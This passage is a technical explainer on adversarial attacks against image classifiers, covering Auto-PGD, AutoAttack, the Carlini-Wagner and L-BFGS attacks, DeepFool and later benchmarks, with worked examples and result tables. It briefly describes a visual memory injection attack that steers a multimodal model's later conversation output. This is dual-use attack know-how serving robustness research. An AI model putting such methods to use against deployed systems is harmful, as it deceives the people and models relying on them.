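Between steps 22 and 41, for example, at least 15 of the 19 steps must raise the loss to satisfy the 75% rule. After each halving, the attack restarts from the image with the highest loss so far. If the step size halves at each of the first seven checkpoints, it falls from 2ε to ε/64.

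Auto-PGD also uses momentum, which carries part of the previous movement into the next one. An ordinary PGD step from the current image xₙ gives a proposal z. The next image is

xₙ₊₁ = P(xₙ + 0.75(z − xₙ) + 0.25(xₙ − xₙ₋₁)),

where P is the projection. Take a pixel that starts at 100 with ε = 4, so that the first step size is 8. If the first sign is positive, the pixel moves to 108 and clipping returns it to 104. If the next sign is negative, the proposal is 96. Without momentum the pixel would jump to 96, but with it the new value is 104 − 6 + 1 = 99. Momentum thus lets pixels take values inside the range even while the steps are large. Dong and colleagues had earlier added momentum to the iterated attack for a different purpose, to improve transfer.

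Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD on 43 networks designed to resist max-norm attacks. With the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks. Most of the exceptions used defences that disrupt the gradient, and on these PGD did best with a constant step size of 2ε.

### Auto-PGD's loss

No step size helps if the gradient is zero. In the formula for the cross-entropy gradient above, every weight approaches zero as the probability of the correct class approaches 1. When that probability is close enough to 1, the computer rounds the weights to exactly zero. The gradient and its sign are then zero, so no pixel changes.

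This can happen without any change in the network's decisions. Suppose the logits are 5 for the correct class and 3 and 1 for the other two. The correct class has a probability of about 0.87, and the gradient is usable. Multiplying all the logits by 100 leaves their order unchanged, but the other two probabilities become so small that they round to zero in single precision, and so does the gradient.

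Carlini and Wagner's loss, the highest wrong logit minus the correct one, avoids the softmax and is positive exactly when the network makes a mistake. But its size still depends on the scale of the logits. Croce and Hein divide it by another difference between logits to get the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(z_y − highest wrong logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit).

In the example, the value is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5, with or without the factor of 100. Adding the same number to every logit does not change the value either.

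For a chosen wrong class t, the numerator becomes z_y − z_t, and the average of the third- and fourth-highest logits replaces the third-highest in the denominator. Without this replacement, the ratio would always be −1 when t was the third-highest class and the network was still correct, so the gradient would be zero. Croce and Hein run the targeted version against each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn. Kurakin and colleagues chose the least likely class because they wanted striking mistakes, but any mistake counts in a robustness test, and the likely classes are usually easier to reach.

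One CIFAR-10 defence shows how much the choice of loss can matter. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy reduced the network's accuracy only from 81.3% to 79.67%, but with the targeted DLR loss, accuracy fell to 41.16%. The average effect of the loss over the 43 networks was smaller, but still larger than that of the step size. The fixed PGD setting that most often did best left an average accuracy of 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.47% with DLR. Auto-PGD left 54.00% and 48.53%, respectively.

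Croce and Hein built AutoAttack by combining Auto-PGD under both losses with FAB, which looks for the smallest successful perturbation, and Square Attack, which uses random search instead of gradients. AutoAttack succeeds on an image if any of these attacks fools the classifier. It is still in use. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) evaluates a new defence with AutoAttack and RobustBench, a public benchmark for comparing robust models.

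### Later refinements

Newer attacks change parts of this procedure. *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (2022) keeps Auto-PGD's rule for the step size but combines each gradient with earlier search directions. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) replaces purely random starting points with better ones. It also uses fewer steps on images that look hard to attack, so that more attacks succeed within the same total number of steps.

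Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, return to probabilities. Their loss is the probability of the most likely wrong class minus that of the correct class. The attack first optimises only one of these probabilities, then the difference between them. In each stage the step size falls smoothly from 2ε towards zero, whether or not the loss is rising. They report that the attack outperformed earlier single attacks on leading RobustBench models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, all of them adversarially trained. The gradient of this loss, like that of cross-entropy, vanishes when the correct class has a probability of almost 1, so the result may not extend to defences with extreme logits.

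The Frank-Wolfe method is an iterated attack that doesn't need projection. At each step, it computes the one-step example that the current gradient would give from the original image, then moves the current image part of the way towards it. The result stays within the budget because any point between two images within the budget is also within it. In *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* (2025), the plain version lowered accuracy more than PGD did for all three types of model and both datasets. Two more elaborate versions did worse than the plain one, possibly because they changed too few pixels.

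## How do Szegedy et al. and Carlini and Wagner search for the smallest change?

Szegedy et al. and Carlini and Wagner both look for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen wrong label, which is called the minimum-distortion problem. Their attacks minimise a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the loss. They repeat the search with different weights and keep the smallest successful perturbation they find.

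### The penalty method

Szegedy and colleagues use the L2 norm, so their version of the problem is

minimise ‖δ‖₂, subject to C(x + δ) = t and 0 ≤ xᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 1 for every pixel value i,

where C(x + δ) is the classifier's label and t is the chosen wrong one. The limits on the pixel values are known as a box constraint, because they confine the image to a box with one dimension per pixel value. A pixel at 0.9 can rise by 0.1 at most, but it can fall by 0.9.

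The condition on the label is the difficult part. An optimiser works by finding small moves that help, but almost every small move leaves the label exactly as it was. The label changes only at the boundary between two classes, so its gradient is zero everywhere else. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replace the condition with the cross-entropy loss for the target label, which changes smoothly:

minimise c‖δ‖ + J(x + δ, t), subject to the same box constraint.

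This penalty method allows images with the wrong label but gives them a high loss. The positive constant c sets how much the size of the perturbation counts relative to the loss. Carlini and Wagner describe the same attack with the squared length ‖δ‖², which is easier to minimise because it is smooth at zero.

### The search over c

A small example shows what c does. Suppose that there are only two classes, that the boundary lies at a distance of 0.5 from the image, and that the target's logit leads the other by 10d − 5 at distance d. With the squared length, the attack minimises

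cd² + log(1 + e^(5 − 10d)).

| c | Distance at the minimum | Probability of the target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 86% | Succeeds, but goes too far |
| 5 | 0.50 | 50% | Reaches the boundary |
| 20 | 0.23 | 7% | Fails |

When c is small, the classifier makes a confident error, but the perturbation is larger than necessary. Raising c shrinks the perturbation until the label no longer changes, so the attacker wants the largest c that still succeeds, which is just under 5 here.

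Szegedy and colleagues write that they search for the "minimum c" that gives the target label. This must be a slip, because c multiplies the distance in their formula, so minimising it would push c towards zero and return a needlessly large perturbation. Carlini and Wagner describe the search as finding the c that gives the closest adversarial example. A simple method is bisection, in which the attacker keeps one value of c that succeeds and one that fails, tries a value between them, and repeats with the narrower interval.

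According to Szegedy and colleagues, this procedure would solve the original problem exactly if the loss were convex. That is true for two classes, but with more classes the loss does not determine the label. If the target class has a probability of 0.4, the classifier chooses it when two other classes have 0.3 each, but not when one other class has 0.6. The perturbation that lowers the loss most for its size may therefore differ from the smallest one that produces the target label.

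The loss of a deep network is not convex, and a slight change in the constant c may make the best perturbation jump from well short of the boundary to well past it. Any successful perturbation still gives an upper limit on the distance to the nearest image with the target label.

### How L-BFGS works

For each value of c, Szegedy et al. ran a version of L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation method, that handles box constraints. Plain gradient descent uses only the slope, so the user has to choose the step size. Newton's method also uses the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes, to predict where the minimum lies. But a full table of curvatures has one entry for every pair of pixel values, or about 615,000 entries for an MNIST digit and 72 billion for an Inception v3 input.

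L-BFGS avoids the table by estimating the curvature from its recent steps. Suppose there is only one variable, and a step of 2 changes the gradient from −6 to −2. The gradient has risen by 2 per unit of distance, so it should reach zero after a further step of 1. With many variables, L-BFGS (the L stands for "limited memory") stores the last few steps and the change in the gradient after each one, and uses them to correct the direction and length of the next step.

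The bounded version first moves the image in a direction that lowers the total, stopping any pixel that reaches 0 or 1. It holds those pixels at their limits and uses the estimated curvature to choose values for the others. It then searches along the line to the proposed image for a point that lowers the total enough, keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. In a later iteration, a pixel at its limit can move back inside the range if the gradient indicates that this would lower the total.

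### Szegedy et al.'s results

On MNIST, Szegedy and colleagues measured the average distortion needed to reduce each model's accuracy on its training images to 0%. Three of the models were linear softmax classifiers with different amounts of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The table gives their per-pixel distortions and the equivalent L2 norms, which are 28 times larger.

| Model | Test error | Distortion per pixel | L2 norm |
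|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weight decay 0.0001 | 7.4% | 0.062 | 1.7 |
| Linear, weight decay 0.01 | 9.4% | 0.1 | 2.8 |
| Linear, weight decay 1 | 20% | 0.14 | 3.9 |
| Sigmoid network, two layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 | 1.6 |
| Sigmoid network, two layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 | 1.8 |
| Autoencoder features with softmax | 1.9% | 0.086 | 2.4 |

The model with a weight decay of 1 was a deliberately extreme case, meant to test whether adversarial examples would still exist. They did, but they needed more than twice as much distortion as for the least regularised linear model. The strong weight decay also raised the test error to 20%.

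Random noise caused far fewer errors than adversarial changes, even when the noise was larger. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors in either sigmoid network, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 caused error rates of 5% and 4.3%.

The attack also worked on much larger networks, including AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier. Szegedy and colleagues made AlexNet label pictures of other things as ostriches. The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065, or about 1.7 brightness levels on the 0–255 scale. They chose the displayed examples at random and report finding a close adversarial example for every image they tried, on every network they studied.

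### Carlini and Wagner's objective

Carlini and Wagner kept the penalty method but reconsidered each of its parts. Their L2 attack solves

minimise ‖δ‖² + c·f(x + δ), subject to the box constraint.

Here c multiplies the second term instead of the distance, so the attacker wants the smallest c for which the attack succeeds. The function f should be zero or negative exactly when the classifier gives the target label. Carlini and Wagner compared seven candidates for f on 1,000 MNIST instances, each with three ways of keeping pixel values valid. For random target labels, the table shows the success rate and the mean L2 distance over successful attacks.

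| What f measures | Change of variables | Clipping inside f | Clipping after each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁: cross-entropy | 4.35 (100%) | 5.21 (100%) | 4.11 (100%) |
| f₂: gap between probabilities | 3.22 (44%) | 8.99 (63%) | 15.06 (74%) |
| f₃: smoothed version of f₂ | 3.47 (44%) | 9.55 (63%) | 15.84 (74%) |
| f₄: target's shortfall from a probability of 0.5 | 4.03 (55%) | 7.49 (71%) | 7.60 (71%) |
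| f₅: logarithm of the target's probability | 3.58 (100%) | 4.20 (100%) | 3.47 (100%) |
| f₆: gap between logits | 3.47 (100%) | 4.11 (100%) | 3.41 (100%) |
| f₇: smoothed version of f₆ | 3.53 (100%) | 4.14 (100%) | 3.43 (100%) |

Carlini and Wagner cannot have run two of the formulas as printed in the paper. The formula for f₁ has the wrong sign, so minimising it would make the target less likely. The formula for f₅ takes the logarithm of 2p − 2, where p is the target's probability, but this logarithm is undefined because 2p − 2 is never positive.

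They chose f₆, the gap between the highest other logit and the target's logit:

f(x′) = max(highest logit other than the target's − z_t, 0).

If the logits are 8 and 3 for two other classes and −1 for the target, f is 9. It falls as the target's logit approaches the highest of the others, and reaches zero when the two are equal. Past that point f stays at zero, so only the distance term remains and the optimiser shrinks the perturbation. If the image slips back across the boundary, f becomes positive again, so the search settles close to the boundary. Cross-entropy keeps falling as the target's probability rises towards 1, so minimising it would keep increasing the classifier's confidence in the target beyond what the attack needs.

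### Why do probabilities work badly?

Carlini and Wagner explain the poor results for probabilities by following the straight line from an image to its adversarial example. The target's logit rises almost linearly along this line, so its probability follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at first and steep later. They report an average gradient of about 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example.

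No single value of c suits both ends of such a curve. Near the original image, c has to be about a million before a reduction in f outweighs the added distance. Once the gradient grows, the same c makes the distance term negligible, and the optimiser takes whatever route to the target lowers f fastest. For f₄, the values of c that the search selected averaged about a million. The gap between logits changes at a much steadier rate, so a moderate c works throughout.

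Carlini and Wagner also apply this explanation to cross-entropy, which they call the worst of the seven objectives. Their table contradicts this ranking, because cross-entropy succeeded every time, while f₂, f₃ and f₄ failed on 26–56% of instances. The distances for cross-entropy were 21–27% longer than those for f₆.

The explanation does not fit targeted cross-entropy very well either. If the target's probability is one in a million, the gradient of that probability with respect to the target's logit is also about one in a million. But the gradient of the probability's negative logarithm is close to −1, because taking the logarithm cancels the tiny factor. In the untargeted case, the gradient of cross-entropy is tiny near a clean image because the loss concerns the correct label, whose probability is almost 1. For targeted attacks, the distances are more plausibly longer because the loss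 continues to reward confidence.

Using logits also avoids the zero gradients that extreme softmax outputs cause. Defensive distillation, a defence that Carlini and Wagner broke, produces such outputs. L-BFGS worked against it again once they replaced cross-entropy with the logit gap.

### Keeping pixel values valid

L-BFGS with bounds handles the box constraint itself, but most optimisers for neural networks do not. Carlini and Wagner tried three ways round this.

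The simplest way to keep pixel values valid is to clip every pixel to the range from 0 to 1 after each step. Carlini and Wagner call this projected gradient descent, although the clipping enforces only the valid range and not a budget around the original image. Clipping can interfere with optimisers that use momentum, because it changes the image without adjusting the accumulated momentum.

The second way lets the stored values go outside the range and clips them only when computing f. A stored value of 1.3 then has the same effect on the classifier as 1.0. Small changes to it don't change f, so the gradient of f is zero there and cannot move the value back into the range.

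The third way, which they adopted, is a change of variables. For each pixel value the attack optimises an unrestricted number wᵢ and sets

xᵢ + δᵢ = ½(tanh(wᵢ) + 1).

The tanh function always lies between −1 and 1, so the pixel always lies between 0 and 1 and needs no clipping. A w of 0 gives a pixel value of 0.5, a w of 1 gives 0.88 and a w of 3 gives 0.998. The curve is never completely flat, but it is nearly flat at the ends, so the same small change in w moves the pixel about 100 times less at w = 3 than at w = 0.

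With f₆, the choice among the three methods made little difference. Clipping after each step gave a mean distance of 3.41, the change of variables gave 3.47, and clipping inside f gave 4.11. The change of variables is therefore more a convenience than a source of the attack's strength, which depended much more on the choice of objective.

### Adam and the binary search

Carlini and Wagner replaced L-BFGS with Adam, a form of gradient descent that uses momentum and scales each variable's step according to the recent size of its gradient. Plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum found equally good solutions, but Adam converged much faster. In 92% of cases, 1,000 iterations brought it within 5% of its best result.

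Carlini and Wagner ran f₆ on MNIST with values of c from 0.01 to 100. The attack rarely succeeded when c was below 0.1 and always succeeded when c was above 1, though the distances grew. Choosing the smallest c that succeeded gave a distance within 5% of the best in 70% of cases and within 30% in 98% of cases. This choice does not always give the smallest distance because the optimiser sometimes misses the true minimum for a given c.

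The attack finds this value by binary search. When comparing objectives, Carlini and Wagner used 20 search steps with 10,000 Adam iterations each, or 200,000 gradient computations for one image and one target. They describe this as more than the attack needs. To reduce the risk of stopping in a poor local minimum, the attack can also start from several random points near the image, no further away than the closest adversarial example found so far.

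### Confidence and rounding

The final version of the objective has one more parameter, κ (kappa):

f(x′) = max(highest logit other than the target's − z_t, −κ).

With κ = 0, the objective stops falling once the target's logit equals the highest of the other logits. With κ = 5, it keeps falling until the target's logit is 5 higher than that, which makes the target e⁵, or about 148, times as probable as the next class. A higher κ requires a larger perturbation but produces a more confident error. Carlini and Wagner set κ to 0 when measuring distances and raised it to make examples that transfer to other models.

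The optimiser treats pixel values as continuous, but an 8-bit image can store only whole brightness levels. Carlini and Wagner therefore round each value to the nearest level after optimising. If rounding makes the attack fail, they repair it by changing one pixel value at a time by whole levels, choosing the most useful change each time. This repair never failed. They count an attack as successful only if the rounded image fools the classifier.

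Most earlier work ignored rounding to whole brightness levels, which seldom matters when every pixel changes by 10% of its range but matters a lot for very small perturbations. On Inception v3, the average L2 distance for a random target was 0.96. Spread evenly over 268,203 values, this would change each by less than half a brightness level, and rounding would erase it.

### Other norms

Carlini and Wagner also built versions for two other measures. The L0 measure counts the pixels that change, regardless of how much. It has no useful gradient, so the L0 attack eliminates pixels one at a time. It runs the L2 attack, estimates how much each pixel contributed by multiplying its change by its gradient, and permanently resets the least useful pixel to its original value. It repeats this with the remaining pixels until the L2 attack fails.

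The gradient of the max norm is nonzero only for the pixel with the largest change. If two pixels have changed by 0.50 and 0.49, the penalty reduces only the first, while the second can grow. On the next step their roles may swap, and the search may go back and forth without progress. Carlini and Wagner instead penalise each change by the amount by which it exceeds a threshold. The threshold starts at 1 and falls by 10% whenever all the changes are below it. After 22 reductions it is below 0.1.

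All three versions succeeded on every image in their tests. The table gives the average size of the perturbation for random target labels.

| Measure | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet (Inception v3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels changed (L0) | 16 | 13 | 410 |
| L2 norm | 1.76 | 0.33 | 0.96 |
| Max norm | 0.16 | 0.013 | 0.006 |

410 pixels is less than 0.5% of the 89,401 in an Inception v3 input. Carlini and Wagner state that the max-norm attack can give an ImageNet picture any desired label by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel value, which would change each value by one level, or about 0.004. The average for random targets was 0.006, about one and a half levels, so the statement cannot hold for every picture and target. It fits the untargeted attack, where the average was 0.004. The max-norm attack did only modestly better than the iterated sign attack.

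### DeepFool

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) came between these two attacks and needs no constant c. It starts from a linear classifier with two classes, whose label depends on the sign of w·x + b. The distance from an image x to the boundary is |w·x + b|/‖w‖₂, and the shortest path to the boundary is parallel to w. If w is (3, 4) and w·x + b is 5, the distance is 1 and the perturbation is (−0.6, −0.8).

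For a deep network, DeepFool replaces each logit with its linear approximation at the current image and calculates the distance to the boundary with every other class. It moves the image to the nearest of these estimated boundaries and repeats both steps until the label changes. It then lengthens the whole perturbation by 2% to make sure the image has crossed the boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that this usually takes fewer than three rounds. The attack is untargeted, since it accepts whichever wrong label is closest.

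They compared it with Szegedy and colleagues' attack by dividing the length of each perturbation by the length of the image.

| Network | DeepFool | Szegedy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 in 0.11 s | 0.25 in over 4 s |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.11 in 0.05 s | 0.12 in over 2 s |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 in 1.1 s | 0.024 in over 50 s |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.030 in 0.22 s | 0.039 in over 7 s |

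DeepFool was at least 30 times faster on every network, and its perturbations were slightly smaller. Its speed made it practical to measure distances on ImageNet, where GoogLeNet needed a perturbation only 0.0019 times as long as the image.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that DeepFool is greedy and may miss the smallest perturbation. It stops once it has crossed a boundary and doesn't look for a smaller perturbation. Carlini and Wagner's attack keeps shrinking the perturbation after it succeeds, which makes the result considerably smaller. When Carlini and Wagner took the easiest wrong label for each image, their average L2 distance was 1.36 on MNIST, compared with 2.11 for DeepFool. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 0.17 and 0.85, and in the untargeted test on ImageNet they were 0.32 and 0.91.

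### The leading attacks in 2025 and 2026

The search over c is the least efficient part of Carlini and Wagner's attack, because each new value requires another run of the optimiser. Newer attacks adjust the balance during a single run. Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN) treats the perturbation's direction and length separately. After each gradient step, it slightly shortens the perturbation if the current image fools the classifier and slightly lengthens it if not. Fast Minimum-Norm (FMN) extends this idea to other norms. ALMA and Primal-Dual Gradient Descent (PDGD) keep a penalty like Szegedy et al.'s but update its weight during the search.

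*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of gradient-based attacks, and its results were updated in 2025. Every attack was allowed 2,000 passes through the network per image, with forward and backward passes counted separately. Attacks that work with a fixed perturbation budget had to search for the smallest successful budget within those 2,000 passes. For each attack, the benchmark plots the network's accuracy against the perturbation budget. The score compares this curve with the one obtained from the smallest perturbation that any attack found for each image. An attack that always matches the best result scores 100%.

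DDN led for the L2 norm on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, though Auto-PGD matched its score of 92.9% on CIFAR-10. σ-zero led for L0, with 98.4% on CIFAR-10 and 99.8% on ImageNet. Auto-PGD led for the max norm, although its designers built it for fixed budgets. Among the older attacks, the best implementation of Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack averaged about 82% over the five CIFAR-10 networks, and DeepFool averaged about 41%. Cinà and colleagues did not test the L-BFGS attack.

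These scores reflect efficiency as well as strength. The allowance of 2,000 passes, which also had to cover the search over c, is a tiny fraction of what Carlini and Wagner originally used. Their attack still did well on the undefended CIFAR-10 network, where its best implementation scored 96%, compared with 98% for DDN. But another library's version scored only 65.3% there, so a weak result may be due to the code or its default settings.

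No single attack finds the smallest perturbation for every image, so Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, combined several and kept the smallest perturbation for each image. Their candidates were seven minimum-distortion attacks, including a new version of Auto-PGD that shrinks its perturbation budget after a success and expands it after a failure. An algorithm chose which attacks to run, and for how long, based on how much each improved the combined result on 17 training models.

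The L2 combination consists of ALMA, PDGD and the new version of Auto-PGD. It omits DDN, the best single L2 attack in the earlier benchmark, because an attack adds little to a combination if the others already find the same perturbations. With 12,000 passes per image, the L2 combination matched or beat AutoAttack over the whole curve on 12 of 13 models that were not used to select the attacks. The max-norm combination did so on 10 of 13.

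At the standard budgets, the L2 combination lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points more than AutoAttack did on average. On one ImageNet model, it cut accuracy to 15.5%, compared with 20.3% for AutoAttack. For the max norm, AutoAttack still lowered accuracy by 0.2 points more on average. Scionis and colleagues warn that all the attacks in their pool rely on gradients, so the combinations can overestimate the robustness of defences that hide or disrupt the gradient.

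## Why, and by how much, do extra gradient steps strengthen an attack?

Extra gradient steps help when changing one pixel alters the effect of changing another. A two-pixel image is enough to show how this works.

### A two-pixel example

Let a and b be the changes to the two pixels, and let the loss be

L(a, b) = a + 0.2b − ab.

The attacker starts at (0, 0), where the loss is 0, and may move each pixel by up to 1 in either direction. The gradient at any point is (1 − b, 0.2 − a). At the start it is (1, 0.2), so both signs are positive and the one-step attack goes to (1, 1). The linear approximation gives a loss of 1.2 there, but the actual loss is 1 + 0.2 − 1 = 0.2.

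The table follows the iterated attack with a step size of 0.25.

| Step | Gradient before the step | New point | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.2) | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.24 |
| 2 | (0.75, −0.05) | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| 3 | (1, −0.3) | (0.75, −0.25) | 0.89 |
| 4 | (1.25, −0.55) | (1, −0.5) | 1.4 |
| 5 | (1.5, −0.8) | (1, −0.75) | 1.6 |
| 6 | (1.75, −0.8) | (1, −1) | 1.8 |

After the first step, a is 0.25. Raising b lowers the loss once a is above 0.2, so the attack starts lowering b at the second step and reaches (1, −1) at the sixth. No allowed point has a higher loss. The loss is linear in each pixel when the other is fixed, so its maximum over the square lies at a corner, and the other three corners have lower losses of 0.2, 0.2 and −2.2.

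Suppose the classifier makes a mistake when the loss is at least 1. Then the iterated attack succeeds and the one-step attack fails. The one-step attack would fail with any budget, because it can only reach points of the form (ε, ε), where the loss is 1.2ε − ε². This loss peaks at 0.36, when ε is 0.6.

A minimum-distortion attack looks for the shortest perturbation with a loss of 1. Under the L2 norm, this is about (0.79, −0.35), with a length of 0.87. The iterated attack's perturbation has a length of 1.41 because the attack keeps raising the loss after the label has changed. Under the max norm, the smallest budget that allows a loss of 1 is about 0.68, at the point (0.68, −0.68). The iterated attack would also find that point if the attacker searched over budgets.

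The one-step attack fails partly because it uses only the signs of the gradient's components. A single step along the full gradient would move b only a fifth as far as a, and would need a length of about 1.30 to reach a loss of 1. That is still 1.5 times as long as the shortest perturbation, and it moves a by 1.27, which exceeds the budget.

### Curvature and overshoot

The loss is curved because of the term −ab. Increasing a by 1 lowers the gradient for b by 1, which the linear approximation ignores. When both pixels move by s, the approximation is wrong by s², so the error is 1 for a step of 1 and 0.0625 for a step of 0.25.

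For any smooth loss, the error of the linear approximation grows roughly with the square of the step size. If an attacker splits a budget ε into K equal steps, each step has an error proportional to (ε/K)², and the K errors add up to a total proportional to ε²/K. Doubling the number of steps halves this total, so the first few extra steps bring most of the benefit. This estimate is only a rough guide for ReLU networks, whose slope changes abruptly from one linear piece to the next. It also covers only how closely an attack can follow the gradient, not whether the gradient leads to the highest loss within the budget.

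The same estimate implies that extra steps gain little when the budget is small. In the example, the one-step attack moves to the best corner for any ε below 0.2. With ε = 0.1, it reaches a loss of 0.11, while moving b the other way would give 0.09. Mądry and colleagues saw this on real classifiers, where the loss for small budgets was often close enough to linear that the one-step attack found adversarial examples near those PGD found.

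With larger budgets, the one-step attack can overshoot because it keeps moving in a direction that raises the loss only at first. In the example, raising the budget from 0.6 to 1 lowers the loss it reaches from 0.36 to 0.2. A perfect fixed-budget attack would never get weaker with a larger budget, because every perturbation allowed under the smaller budget is still allowed under the larger one.

### Where do the steps lead?

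An attacker who recomputes the gradient can still get stuck. If the iterated attack in the example starts from (−0.8, 0.6), it moves to (−0.55, 0.85) and then to (−0.3, 1). There the gradient for a is zero and b is at its limit, so the attack stops with a loss of 0.2. With very small steps, about 18% of random starting points get stuck this way. Restarting solves the problem in this example, since five random starts would all fail only about once in 5,000 attempts.

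Real loss surfaces have many thousands of dimensions, so only experiments can show how often attacks get stuck. To test this, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD 100,000 times per image, and the runs ended at widely separated points with similar losses. They also plotted the loss during 20 runs for each of several images. The loss rose fairly steadily and levelled off after a small number of steps, as the ε²/K estimate would suggest.

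In the same study, the perturbations at different maxima were at angles close to 90° to each other. Along the straight line between two maxima, the loss dipped by a constant factor in the middle but stayed considerably higher than at a random point within the budget. The maxima PGD found were therefore not isolated peaks, and PGD could reach one from almost any starting point.

The study also found that as the budget grew, the perturbations correlated less with the original gradient, and some even pointed partly against it. A single step along the gradient's signs cannot produce such a perturbation.

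None of this proves that PGD finds the worst perturbation. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that isolated maxima with much higher losses could exist. They ran a gradient method 100,000 times without finding any, but such runs would miss a maximum that gradients seldom lead to. They claim security only against attackers who rely on gradients, and compare this limit to the assumption in modern cryptography that an attacker has limited computing time.

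The result also depends on the network. With logit squeezing, the defence that Mosbach and colleagues examined, only a few of 10,000 starts worked on some images. Even when the final losses are similar, some may lie just above the level at which the label changes and others just below it. On the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist attacks, using 20 starts instead of 1 lowered accuracy from 91.8% to 89.3%.

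Restarts still help against newer architectures. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) attacked vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, and CLIP models, which match images to text. Three random starts per image raised PGD's success rate on all four datasets but did not change which type of model was more vulnerable. A single start would therefore have been enough to compare the models, though it would have made each look more robust than it was.

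The number of useful steps depends on the attacker's goal. *Visual Memory Injection Attacks for Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) describes an attack on models that take images and text, meant to produce a particular output later in a conversation. Against Qwen3-VL, 500 steps gave moderate success and 2,000 gave substantially more for almost all conversation lengths, but 8,000 brought no consistent further gain. On a conversation not used during optimisation, 8,000 steps did worse than 2,000 because the perturbation had become too specific to the conversations it was optimised on.

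### Error rates at a fixed budget

Kurakin and colleagues measured the error rates of four undefended ImageNet networks on 1,000 images each, with a budget of 16 on the 0–255 scale.

| Network | One-step | Iterated | Iterated, least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 65% | 78% | 100% |
| Inception v3, second copy | 66% | 79% | 99% |
| Inception v3 with ELU units | 70% | 74% | 100% |
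| Inception v4 | 62% | 73% | 99% |

The two copies of Inception v3 differ only in their random initial weights and the order of their training images. On the network with ELU units, a smoother alternative to ReLU units, the iterated attack gained only 4 percentage points over the one-step attack, compared with 11 to 13 on the others.

Extra steps make a bigger difference to top-5 error, a stricter measure that counts a mistake only if the correct label is not among the five most probable. On the first Inception v3 network, top-5 error was 46% for the one-step attack, 76% for the iterated attack and 94% for the least-likely-class attack. The one-step attack often only pushes the correct label down a few places.

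The effect of the budget is clearer in their results for the full set of 50,000 validation images. The table gives the accuracy of an undefended Inception v3 network, which was about 78% without an attack.

| Attack | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step, least likely class | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| Iterated | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| Iterated, least likely class | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |

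Accuracy fell to 0.7% only when the attack combined extra steps with a distant target. At budgets of 2 and 4, one step towards the least likely class did slightly more damage than the untargeted iterated attack, although the iterated attack computed more gradients. Much of the 99–100% error rate in the first table therefore comes from the choice of target, and comparing 65% with 78% better measures what extra steps add to an untargeted attack.

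The attacks again differ more in top-5 accuracy than in top-1 accuracy. At a budget of 16, the one-step attack in this table left the correct label in first place for 29.5% of images and among the top five for 57.2%. For the untargeted iterated attack, the figures were 25.9% and 28.8%. When the iterated attack succeeded, it nearly always pushed the correct label out of the top five.

#### Why does a larger budget help the one-step attack so little?

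Kurakin and colleagues found that the untargeted one-step attack halved the network's accuracy even at a budget of 2. Accuracy then stayed at about that level up to a budget of 32, and approached zero only as the budget grew to 128.

They attribute this to the noise of size ε that the attack adds to the whole image. At high budgets the noise destroys the content, so that people can't recognise the picture either, which accounts for the final fall in accuracy. Overshoot is a better explanation for the flat part. The signs of the first gradient are reliable only near the original image, so a larger budget takes the image further in a direction that may have stopped raising the loss. The one-step row in the table fits this account, since accuracy rose from 27.2% to 29.5% when the budget doubled from 8 to 16, which could not happen if the attack always found the most damaging change within its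 budget.

The iterated attacks make finer perturbations, which do not have to use the whole budget for every pixel. The untargeted iterated attack did more damage than the one-step attack up to a budget of about 48, but larger budgets did not improve it further. Above that level, the one-step attack has an advantage mainly because it makes the picture unrecognisable. However, the finer perturbations are less likely to fool another model or to survive being photographed.

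Extra steps can add less on MNIST at the usual large budget of ε = 0.3. The one-step attack alone cut the accuracy of an undefended network trained by Mądry and colleagues from 99.2% to 6.4%.

### The smallest successful budget

Carlini and Wagner compared the attacks by the smallest perturbation each needed. They searched over ε for both the one-step and the iterated attack, and kept the smallest value that produced the required label. The iterated attack used steps of 1/256. The table gives the mean max-norm distortion on the 0–1 scale, with the success rate in brackets.

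| Test | One-step | Iterated | Carlini and Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, easiest label | 0.22 (100%) | 0.14 (100%) | 0.13 (100%) |
| MNIST, random label | 0.26 (42%) | 0.19 (100%) | 0.16 (100%) |
| MNIST, hardest label | none (0%) | 0.26 (100%) | 0.23 (100%) |
| CIFAR-10, easiest label | 0.015 (99%) | 0.0078 (100%) | 0.0092 (100%) |
| CIFAR-10, random label | 0.029 (51%) | 0.014 (100%) | 0.013 (100%) |
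| CIFAR-10, hardest label | 0.34 (1%) | 0.023 (100%) | 0.019 (100%) |
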